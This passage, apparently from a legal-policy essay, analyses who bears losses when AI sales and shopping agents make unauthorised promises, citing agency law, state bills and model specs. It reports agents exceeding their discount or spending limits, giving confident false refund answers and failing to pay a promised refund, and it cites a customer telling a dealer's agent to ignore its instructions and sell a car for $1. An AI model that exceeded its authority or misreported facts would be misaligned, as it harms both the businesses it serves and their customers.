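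- software that blocks any offer above the limit costs the large retailer $50,000 a year and a small shop $1,000;
- an employee needs five minutes to approve a sale, which costs $2.50 at $30 an hour;
- a customer's check takes ten minutes of the customer's time and five of an employee's, which together cost $7.50.

The table compares these illustrative costs with the expected loss over a year. In the last row, the small shop has a one-in-ten chance of making a single 80% offer, which would cost it $7,000. Only a customer who receives that offer needs to check.

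| Situation | Expected loss | Software limit | Staff approve every sale | Customers check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large retailer, 2% of conversations go wrong | $5 million | $50,000 | $1.25 million | $3.75 million |
| Large retailer, 0.15% go wrong | $375,000 | $50,000 | $1.25 million | $3.75 million |
| Small shop with 1,000 conversations, 2% go wrong | $5,000 | $1,000 | $1,250 | $3,750 |
| The same shop, 0.15% go wrong | $375 | $1,000 | $1,250 | $3,750 |
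| The same shop, possible 80% offer | $700 | $1,000 | $1,250 | $0.75 |

For ordinary discounts, the software limit is the cheapest precaution in every row of the table. Customers cannot tell which 15% offers are unauthorised, so every customer who received one would have to check. Only the retailer can buy the software. When the small shop's agent rarely makes mistakes, no precaution is worth its cost, and the shop should honour the few unauthorised discounts because it can spread $375 over a year's sales.

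The answer changes for the 80% offer because the customer can recognise that it is unauthorised. The customer could prevent a $7,000 loss with one message to the shop, whereas software bought only to stop such offers would cost more than it saved.

It is harder to decide who should bear the loss when the offer is 40% off, which costs the retailer $3,000 if it is a mistake. If half of such offers are genuine, two checks costing $15 prevent one mistake on average, so checking seems clearly worthwhile if an employee is available before the offer expires. Otherwise, a customer who waits may lose a genuine saving of $4,000. The deployer largely controls how much a check costs, so it should not benefit from making checks difficult.

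The table overstates the loss from each mistake, because an excessive discount mostly moves money from the retailer to the customer. The waste comes from things like arguments with staff, a delivery van hired for nothing and legal costs. If that waste came to $50 per mistake, the large retailer's expected loss at the 0.15% rate would be only $37,500, and even the software would not be worth buying. Checks by every customer would still be the most expensive precaution.

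Litigation can quickly become the largest cost of a dispute. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, includes an estimate that one court day costs the state about $10,500 in staff time. If one in a hundred disputes over $500 took a day in court, that would add $105 to the average cost of a dispute. A rule that lets both sides predict the result is therefore valuable even if it sometimes puts the loss on the wrong party.

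### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 became law in October 2025 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability or the comparative fault of others.

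The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) defends the bill mainly by arguing that companies facing liability have a financial reason to test and monitor their systems. It cites Air Canada's chatbot case as an attempt to use the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but finds no defendant who has succeeded with it.

TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill could create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability and user error. The legislature largely addressed this objection in September 2025 by amending the bill to preserve other defences. But the amendment strengthens a different criticism, that the law may change very little, because a deployer barred from arguing that the AI acted on its own can still argue that the AI's actions were unforeseeable.

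*Law at the Speed of AI* suggests how a court might respond to that argument. In negligence law, the defendant generally needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. A retailer that knows AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions can foresee an unauthorised discount, even if it could not have predicted the conversation that led to one.

AB 316 fits Case A less well than it fits a case like Jake Moffatt's, in which a chatbot's false statement about refunds caused a loss. The customer in Case A complains that the retailer will not sell at $8,500. If the retailer replies that the agent had no authority to offer that price, it is disputing the contract, not blaming the AI for an injury. AB 316 might not affect that reply.

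Comparative fault also works differently in the two cases. If a customer loses $650 because of a chatbot's false answer, and a court finds the customer 30% at fault for ignoring a clear correction, the court might award $455. A contract claim rarely allows a split like this, because the price either binds the retailer or does not.

### New York's unfinished bill

New York has considered a law aimed more directly at customer service. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), known as A222A, covers chatbots that businesses use in place of human representatives. It would prevent a business from disclaiming liability if its chatbot gave a customer materially misleading, incorrect or contradictory information that caused a financial loss, even if the business had told the customer that they were talking to a chatbot. The business would also have to ensure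 that the chatbot's answers matched the business's formal policies.

PolicyRisk's *Relates to liability for misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information* (2025) lists the bill as still in committee, with no action since 5 March 2026. It will lapse at the end of the year unless the legislature passes it. According to the New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (2025), the state has enacted related rules on companion chatbots, which people use for social contact.

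A222A would release a business that corrected the information and substantially cured the harm within 30 days of learning of it. In Case A, the retailer could perhaps do this by paying the $200 the customer had spent on a van, without honouring the discount. This is a sensible compromise for a single mistake, but it weakens the business's incentive to prevent mistakes. Suppose 750 customers of the large retailer accept unauthorised discounts, the retailer refuses to honour them, and each customer loses $200, for a total of $150,000. If only one in ten complains, the retailer can cure their harm for $15,000, much less than the $50,000 software limit.

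The bill's other weakness is that it neither requires reasonable reliance nor excludes customers who manipulate a chatbot. A customer in Case B who had paid for delivery could try to recover that cost despite having caused the false offer. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a narrower bill from August about chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals, protects an operator if the user intentionally got around its safeguards. Adding the same exception to A222A could fix this problem.

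The amended bill would also cover very small businesses, because it drops the first version's limit to organisations with more than 20 employees (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A222A*, 2025). Customers of a small shop can lose as much from a false promise as customers of a large one. But a duty to make every answer match its policies could cost a small shop more than the mistakes would.

### Could unconscionability fill the gap?

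Cheong and Zou want courts to rely more on unconscionability, the rule against enforcing bargains that are too unfair. Traditional versions of the doctrine require that a stronger party knowingly exploit a weaker party's serious disadvantage. Knowledge is hard to prove when a business deals with thousands of people through software whose behaviour it does not fully understand. Cheong and Zou would therefore also ask what a reasonable business in that position ought to have known about the risks.

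They find a promising model in Australian consumer law, which can apply to a whole "system of conduct" even if no particular victim is identified. In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a college removed two controls that had protected students from misconduct by course advisers and from unsuitable enrolments that left them in debt. Australia's highest court held that the college had acted unconscionably. One judge, Justice Gordon, inferred from the system's design that the college had intended to increase its profits through the exploitation that the controls had limited.

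The same reasoning could apply to a deployer that knows its AI agent promises refunds the company will not pay, and removes a check on those promises because they increase sales. A court would not have to identify an employee who intended to deceive any particular customer. This approach could deal with repeated broken promises better than hundreds of small contract claims.

Cheong and Zou's second model is the American "sliding scale", under which strong evidence of unfair terms can make up for weaker evidence of an unfair bargaining process, and vice versa. In one California case, a borrower who could not get a loan elsewhere agreed to 200% interest on $99,000. The court refused to enforce the rate, about ten times the usual one, and said that even slight procedural unfairness would have been enough.

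This American rule lets a court refuse to enforce a contract or a term. It would do little for the customer in Case A, who wants a court to enforce a promise, and is more useful to someone trying to escape a harsh bargain that an AI agent made. The court may consider only whether the bargain was unconscionable when the parties made it, whereas the Australian statute also covers what a business does afterwards.

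The main drawback of both models is uncertainty. Singapore's highest court rejected a broad doctrine of unconscionability because it thought this would leave judges too much room for subjective decisions, and the majority in *Quoine* preferred a narrow version for the same reason. Cheong and Zou add to the problem by suggesting that opaque software can itself put customers at a special disadvantage. Few shoppers understand how any online seller sets its prices, so this disadvantage could exist in almost every automated sale. Courts would need to require something more, such as a known fault that the deployer chose not to fix.

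### Is European consumer law ready?

*Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, concludes that EU consumer law has important gaps because it assumes that a human makes each purchase. For example, an online buyer must explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay, usually by pressing a button, and it is unclear whether an AI agent can do this for its user. EU consumer law also offers little specific guidance on whether the consumer, the agent's provider or the seller should bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing or exceeds a spending limit.

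Busch favours gradual reform. The EU would first clarify how existing rules apply to AI agents and fill the most serious gaps through the planned Digital Fairness Act. Later it would build consumer protections into the technical protocols that agents use to trade. Agents that buy without a human check would have to meet stricter design rules, possibly including a "circuit-breaker" that requires the user to confirm any purchase above a certain value.

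A circuit-breaker that requires the consumer to confirm large purchases could cost little. Suppose a consumer's AI agent makes 100 purchases a year, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong as in Case C, where the agent spends $5,000 despite a $500 limit. If the consumer can resell the goods for $3,500, the expected loss is $150 a year. Confirming every purchase, at 30 seconds each, would take $25 worth of the consumer's time a year. If only five purchases exceed $300, confirming just those would take $1.25 worth and would still stop the $5,000 order. The rule should also count the total across orders, so that an agent cannot avoid it by splitting a purchase.

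Busch acknowledges that the EU could regulate too early, while the technology is still changing, but considers acting too late the greater risk. The EU regulated online platforms only after a few companies had become dominant, which made intervention difficult and costly. That comparison is a stronger argument for an early rule on who bears losses than for early technical rules, because a rule on losses does not depend on which protocol businesses use. Busch accepts that lawmakers cannot write effective rules for protocols until it is clearer which ones businesses will adopt.

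Busch does not propose such a rule. In Case C, the cost of precautions favours placing the risk on the agent's provider, which can build in a confirmation step once for all its users. But the provider should not pay if it asked the user to confirm a clearly displayed total of $5,000 and the user agreed.

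## What should agents be trained to do when they make commitments?

Developers should train AI agents to promise only what their principals have authorised, and to ask when they are unsure, because the law will often hold the principal to what the agent writes. Agency and contract law already contain most of the rules an agent would need. Human agents have personal reasons to follow these rules, since they can lose a job or a lawsuit. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling human agents, might not work for software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. More therefore depends on how developers train the agent to behave.

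### Norms the law already supplies

Under section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a legal agent's actual authority includes what the principal's instructions reasonably imply. *AI Agents and the Law*, by Riedl and Desai, gives the example of an agent that has $100 for an overnight delivery and can choose between UPS at $95 and the postal service at $75. If the postal service has been unreliable lately, the agent may reasonably pay the extra $20.

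An AI agent should likewise read an instruction as its principal would reasonably mean it, which can be narrower than the literal meaning. Suppose the consumer in Case C writes, "Get me a desk and a chair, no more than $500." The agent finds a desk for $450 and a chair for $400, each under $500. It should reply, "I took $500 as the limit for both together. My best matches total $850. Should I look for cheaper ones?"

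Some instructions are unclear even to a careful reader. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs. An order for groceries seems to imply "at the best price available", but during a bird flu outbreak the user might refuse even that price.

Under the implied warranty of authority in section 6.10 of the Restatement, a person who claims to make a contract for someone else, but has no power to bind them, must compensate the other side for its loss, including the benefit it expected from the contract. The warranty does not arise if the person gives notice that they are not making one, or if the other side knows they lack authority. It would not usually matter in Case A, because a clerk with apparent authority has the power to bind the retailer and would answer only to the retailer for breaking instructions. It matters when the principal is not bound by the contract,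 as East Asia was not after one of its directors signed away its shares.

An AI agent has no money to pay such a claim, so its training has to make it honest about its authority, as the warranty encourages people to be. When the customer in Case A asks for 15% off, the agent should answer, "I can take 10% off, which makes it $9,000. Our staff would have to approve anything more." It should never say that it has full discretion over prices.

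The law of negligent misrepresentation supports training agents to say when they don't know a fact instead of guessing. Air Canada had to pay damages because its chatbot gave a confident wrong answer about refunds. Suppose the customer in Case A asks whether they can return a sofa after assembling it, and the agent's instructions do not cover assembled furniture. A good answer is, "I don't know our rule on that. I can ask our staff before you order." A guess might be right nine times in ten, but the customer could not tell which answers were guesses.

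When a customer asks for unusual terms, an agent can keep the discussion a negotiation by making clear that someone still has to approve the deal. Early in Case B, for example, the customer might ask for 25% off because they are furnishing a whole flat. The agent could reply, "I'll pass that on to our sales manager. It isn't an offer unless she confirms it by email." When the customer later asks for an absurd 80% off, the agent can simply refuse without involving the manager.

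A buyer cannot safely accept an offer it knows to be a mistake, so an agent that notices an apparent mistake should ask the seller about it. If the shopping agent in Case C finds a sofa for $30 that every other shop sells for $3,000, it should write to the seller, "Your site lists this sofa at $30. Is that correct?"

An agent should also report and correct its own mistakes quickly. Section 10 of UETA protects only people who act promptly after discovering an error, and legal agents must pass on important facts to their principals. Suppose the agent in Case A offers 15%, then rereads its instructions. If the customer has not yet accepted, it can write, "I made a mistake. My limit is 10%, so I have to withdraw the 15% offer." If the customer has accepted, there is probably a contract, and the agent cannot undo it by admitting the mistake. It should alert the staff and tell the customer that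 someone will be in touch about the price. If it told the customer that the sale was off, it might be making a second false statement, this time about the customer's rights.

If a promise was within the agent's authority, the agent should keep it. The vending agent's promise of a $3.50 refund was not a mistake, but the agent never paid the refund. An agent can avoid this failure by issuing the refund before it ends the conversation, or by giving the task to someone who will.

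### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, covers most of these norms in detail. This is the October 2025 version, and OpenAI has revised it several times since. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganises the rules around five values. One is care, which includes following professional norms and doing work people can rely on, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the 2025 text is still a useful guide.

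That text requires an agent to stay strictly within a scope that it and the user both understand. The scope should specify which sub-goals the agent may pursue, how much money and time it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London without naming a budget, and the model proposes a limit of $4,000 before it books anything. The agent must not exceed its scope even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. Any agents it hands work to must keep to the same scope.

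Two other examples resemble Cases A and B. In one, a customer service agent has no authority to give free shipping, but the customer's saved preferences tell it to grant any shipping discount they ask for. In the other, a customer tells a car dealer's agent to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. The agent should refuse in both cases. Mowshowitz complains that many examples in the new version have answers so obvious that they teach the model little about difficult cases, and the same is true of these older ones. A harder example would involve an agent that can give discounts of up to 10% and a customer who wants 12% because their last sofa arrived three weeks late. The agent should offer 10% and pass the complaint to staff, but many models would lean toward granting the extra 2% because the request is fair.

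OpenAI's honesty rule is that, by default, its models should not mislead users, developers or third parties. Silence breaks this rule only if the information withheld would change the user's understanding. A shopping agent therefore need not tell a seller that its user would pay up to $500, and the law does not require that of buyers either. The rule also does not clearly require the agent to point out the seller's pricing error. A developer can override the default with an explicit instruction, but OpenAI's usage policies may still forbid the deception, and its rule on obeying the law outranks any developer instruction.

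OpenAI's chain of command also departs from agency law in how it treats customers. A developer's instructions outrank a user's, but the model should still honour the user's requests if no higher instruction conflicts with them. On a shop's website, the developer is the shop or its supplier, and the user is the customer. In law the customer is the counterparty, and a salesperson does not take orders from the counterparty. The difference matters most when a retailer forgets to set a discount limit. A human clerk with no instructions about discounts would probably assume that they needed permission to give one, but a model trained to honour users' requests might give one without permission. Developers could close this gap by training models to require the business's authorisation for any price concession.

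Two recent changes bring OpenAI's Model Spec closer to the norms above. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the October version also instructs models to make errors and risks visible. The article cites OpenAI's warning that its deployed models do not yet fully reflect the spec.

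Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Lawfare describes it as a set of high-level values that inform the model's responses without dictating them, and that override other instructions from Anthropic or a user. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says the central aim is for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", which includes high standards of honesty. More specific guidelines are subordinate to the constitution and should never conflict with it.

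The two approaches could lead to different behaviour. Suppose a retailer tells its agent to hurry customers by inventing a rival buyer for a sofa. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, the retailer's explicit instruction overrides the default against lying, so the agent should refuse only if it recognises that the trick is illegal. If Claude's values work as Lawfare describes, Claude should refuse even if the trick is legal. General values also cover situations nobody thought to list, but a business can test much more easily whether an agent obeys a $4,000 limit than whether it is wise.

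### How often should an agent ask?

An agent that asked about everything would be useless, and its questions would soon stop protecting people. OpenAI's 2025 text warns that constant requests for trivial approvals could teach people to approve everything automatically. Under that text, the model should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of a question.

Under Learned Hand's test, an agent should ask the user before committing if the question would cost less than the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose an agent is about to book a non-refundable $400 hotel room and there is a 5% chance that it has the wrong dates. The expected loss is $20, while a question takes a minute of the user's time, worth 50 cents at $30 an hour, so the agent should ask. If it is buying a phone cable that the user could send back for $3, the same 5% chance of error gives an expected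 loss of 15 cents, so it should buy the cable without asking.

The calculation is harder for open-ended tasks. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, and asks when and how often the agent should seek the user's consent. No single question to the user would settle that, but the user and agent could agree on a scope at the start. For example, the agent may buy up to $2,000 of inventory at a time but must ask before it borrows money or signs a lease.

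OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino version of its release notes, describes a much stricter rule for ChatGPT Wallet. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the merchant, items and total, then authorises the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. That is sensible while people make a few purchases a week through an agent, but anyone who buys dozens of small things may stop reading the screen.

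Frequent requests for approval sometimes mean that the principal has set the agent's limit wrong. If a retailer's staff approve 95% of its agent's requests to offer 12% off, the retailer should raise the agent's limit to 12% so that no one has to wait for approval.

### Loyalty to the user and honesty to the seller

Riedl and Desai argue that computer science has neglected loyalty and the third parties an agent deals with, two central subjects of agency law. AI companies have mostly trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Suppose a user wants an item for less than $500, and a shopping agent finds it at $425 and at $450. The agent buys the $450 one because the company behind it has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty.

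Computer scientists tend to think about only the agent and its programmer or user, which leaves out third parties. The law also considers the seller, who needs to know that there is a principal to decide whether to deal with that principal. Riedl and Desai want developers to include loyalty and this kind of disclosure in what they mean by honesty and harmlessness. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, they treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, which software engineers can pursue by their own methods.

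OpenAI's 2025 text goes part of the way towards a duty of loyalty to users. It bars models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI, so a model should not push a user towards a paid plan they do not need. But because developers outrank users, the company that builds a shopping agent could still tell it to prefer partner stores and not to mention cheaper ones. A real duty of loyalty would also have to protect users from the developer.

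Loyalty also complicates the norm about pricing errors. The user would love to get a $3,000 sofa for $30, but will almost certainly lose the chance if the agent asks the seller about the price. Should a loyal agent keep quiet and buy the sofa?

The user would probably not keep the sofa. A seller can usually cancel a sale if the buyer knew of the mistake, and the agent's own log may prove that it had noticed. By then the user might have given away the old sofa. The user therefore gains much less from the agent's silence than it first appears. At $1,500 the agent should just buy, because half-price sales are common and no buyer has to talk a seller out of one. At $600 the agent might reasonably tell the user, "This price may be a mistake, and the seller could cancel. Shall I check with them first?"

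However, some users would rather not receive that message, because knowing what it says could make them lose the bargain. A provider might attract bargain hunters by selling an agent that never sends it. Training alone cannot prevent this, since the provider decides how to train the agent, but courts could discourage it by treating users as knowing whatever their agents recognised.

### Should an agent obey the law against its principal's wishes?

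*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey human laws. It notes that people already use computers to commit crimes and torts, and that a capable agent could commit them on someone's behalf. An earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, defines a law-following AI as one that rigorously complies with a defined set of human rules, interprets them by legal methods, and treats itself as bound by them as a person would be. Such an AI would comply even if its principal did not want it to.

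A law-following agent would refuse to falsely tell customers that their refund rights had expired. It would help less in Case A, because the retailer's 10% limit is a private instruction, not a law, and the retailer could change it at any time.

This proposal is also awkward to apply to contracts. Suppose the retailer decides not to honour the 15% discount and tells its agent to cancel the order. Breaking a contract is not usually a crime, and the retailer may honestly believe that it has a defence such as mistake. An agent that insisted on delivering the sofa would be deciding a dispute that a court should settle. A better rule would have the agent cancel the order but not lie to the customer about what it offered or delete the record of the conversation.

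In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) examines the proposal's legal basis and technical feasibility, and identifies its main innovation as giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. For commercial promises, an agent's legal duties matter less than how it behaves, because an agent that breached them could not pay damages. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a more urgent case in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, which concerns agents that exercise government power. Many details remain open. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not attempt to state a consensus.

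One objection is that law differs between places. If a shopper in Munich uses an agent to buy from a shop in Texas, it may be unclear which rules the agent should follow. OpenAI's 2025 text ties legal compliance to factors such as where the developer and the user are, but does not mention where the seller is. In a comment on *Law-Following AI 1*, its author answered a similar objection by pointing out that the proposal covers only a defined set of laws.

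Legal differences between jurisdictions cause less trouble for commitments than one might expect. Courts in California and Singapore disagree about when a buyer's suspicion releases the seller, but an agent that asks about a suspicious price satisfies both. So does an agent that stays within its limits and admits what it doesn't know. These norms are sometimes stricter than local law, but following them rarely disadvantages the principal much. Where a local rule changes what the agent should do, as with European consumers' 14-day right to cancel, the deployer can put it in the agent's instructions.

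### Would liability on deployers be enough?

If deployers pay for their agents' unauthorised promises, they will want agents that make fewer of them, and developers will compete to supply such agents. On this view, nobody needs to agree on norms for training. Deployers can also use simpler tools, such as a checkout that rejects any price below the minimum, and these are more dependable than training a model to behave well.

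The argument works best for a large retailer that can test several models and negotiate with their suppliers. A small shop can do neither and takes whatever model its chatbot company uses. Contract terms often leave the loss with the shop or the chatbot company, so the developer that could fix the fault may feel little pressure to do so. Many losses, like the unpaid $3.50 refund, are also too small for anyone to claim, so liability gives nobody a reason to prevent them.

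A checkout limit that blocks a sale at $8,500 also can't stop an agent from promising that price in the chat or giving a wrong answer about returns. Training is the main way to reduce such statements, while liability rules determine who pays for the ones that remain. Deployers' liability also gives developers a practical target for training, because a promise that a court would enforce against the deployer is the kind a model should not make without authority.

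### Do reliable agents bind their users more tightly?

As training makes agents more reliable, it becomes more reasonable to rely on them, so each mistake is more likely to bind the people who use them. A retailer could spend heavily on a better agent and find that customers can now hold the retailer to mistaken offers it could once have disowned.

Suppose the large retailer with a million discount conversations a year authorises 1,000 offers of 40% off, and its agent makes some others by mistake. Customers cannot tell the two kinds apart, and half of them accept. Each mistaken offer costs the retailer $3,000 if it has to honour it. Suppose also that a court would consider reliance reasonable once at least 90% of such offers were authorised. The 90% figure is illustrative, and no court has set one like it.

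| Mistaken 40% offers a year | Share of 40% offers that are genuine | Do the mistaken offers bind the retailer? | Cost of honouring them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | No | $0 |
| 250 | 80% | No | $0 |
| 100 | 91% | Yes | $150,000 |
| 10 | 99% | Yes | $15,000 |

The retailer's liability jumps when the agent becomes good enough to trust, then falls as the remaining errors disappear. A retailer with 250 mistaken offers a year would pay more after a modest improvement, so it has a reason not to improve the agent. But the table doesn't include the retailer's losses from using an unreliable agent. If customers cannot trust a 40% offer, they cannot trust the 1,000 genuine ones either, so staff must confirm each one or lose the sale.

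Courts can also avoid most of the jump by asking what a customer would reasonably believe about a human salesperson in the same role, rather than making reasonable reliance depend on an error rate that customers never see. A retailer would then gain nothing by keeping its agent slightly unreliable. It could still limit its liability honestly by telling customers what the agent may offer.

Training can also change the meaning of an agent's words. If agents usually announce when an offer needs approval, an offer without that warning will look final. If buyers' agents usually ask about suspicious prices, a seller may treat an order without a question as deliberate. An agent that only sometimes follows these norms could then mislead people more than one that never does. OpenAI's published rules do not create apparent authority by themselves, because they come from the model's developer, not the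 retailer. But if enough agents follow such rules, they may become a trade custom, which courts take into account.

Consumers face the same effect but can't spread the loss as a retailer can. As shopping agents become more reliable, a seller will have less reason to doubt an odd order, and the consumer in Case C will find it harder to escape a $5,000 purchase. But reliability also makes it much cheaper for the provider to offer a guarantee. If errors in one in 1,000 purchases cost a consumer $150 a year, cutting the rate to one in 100,000 reduces the cost to $1.50, and a provider that trusts its agent could include the guarantee in the subscription.
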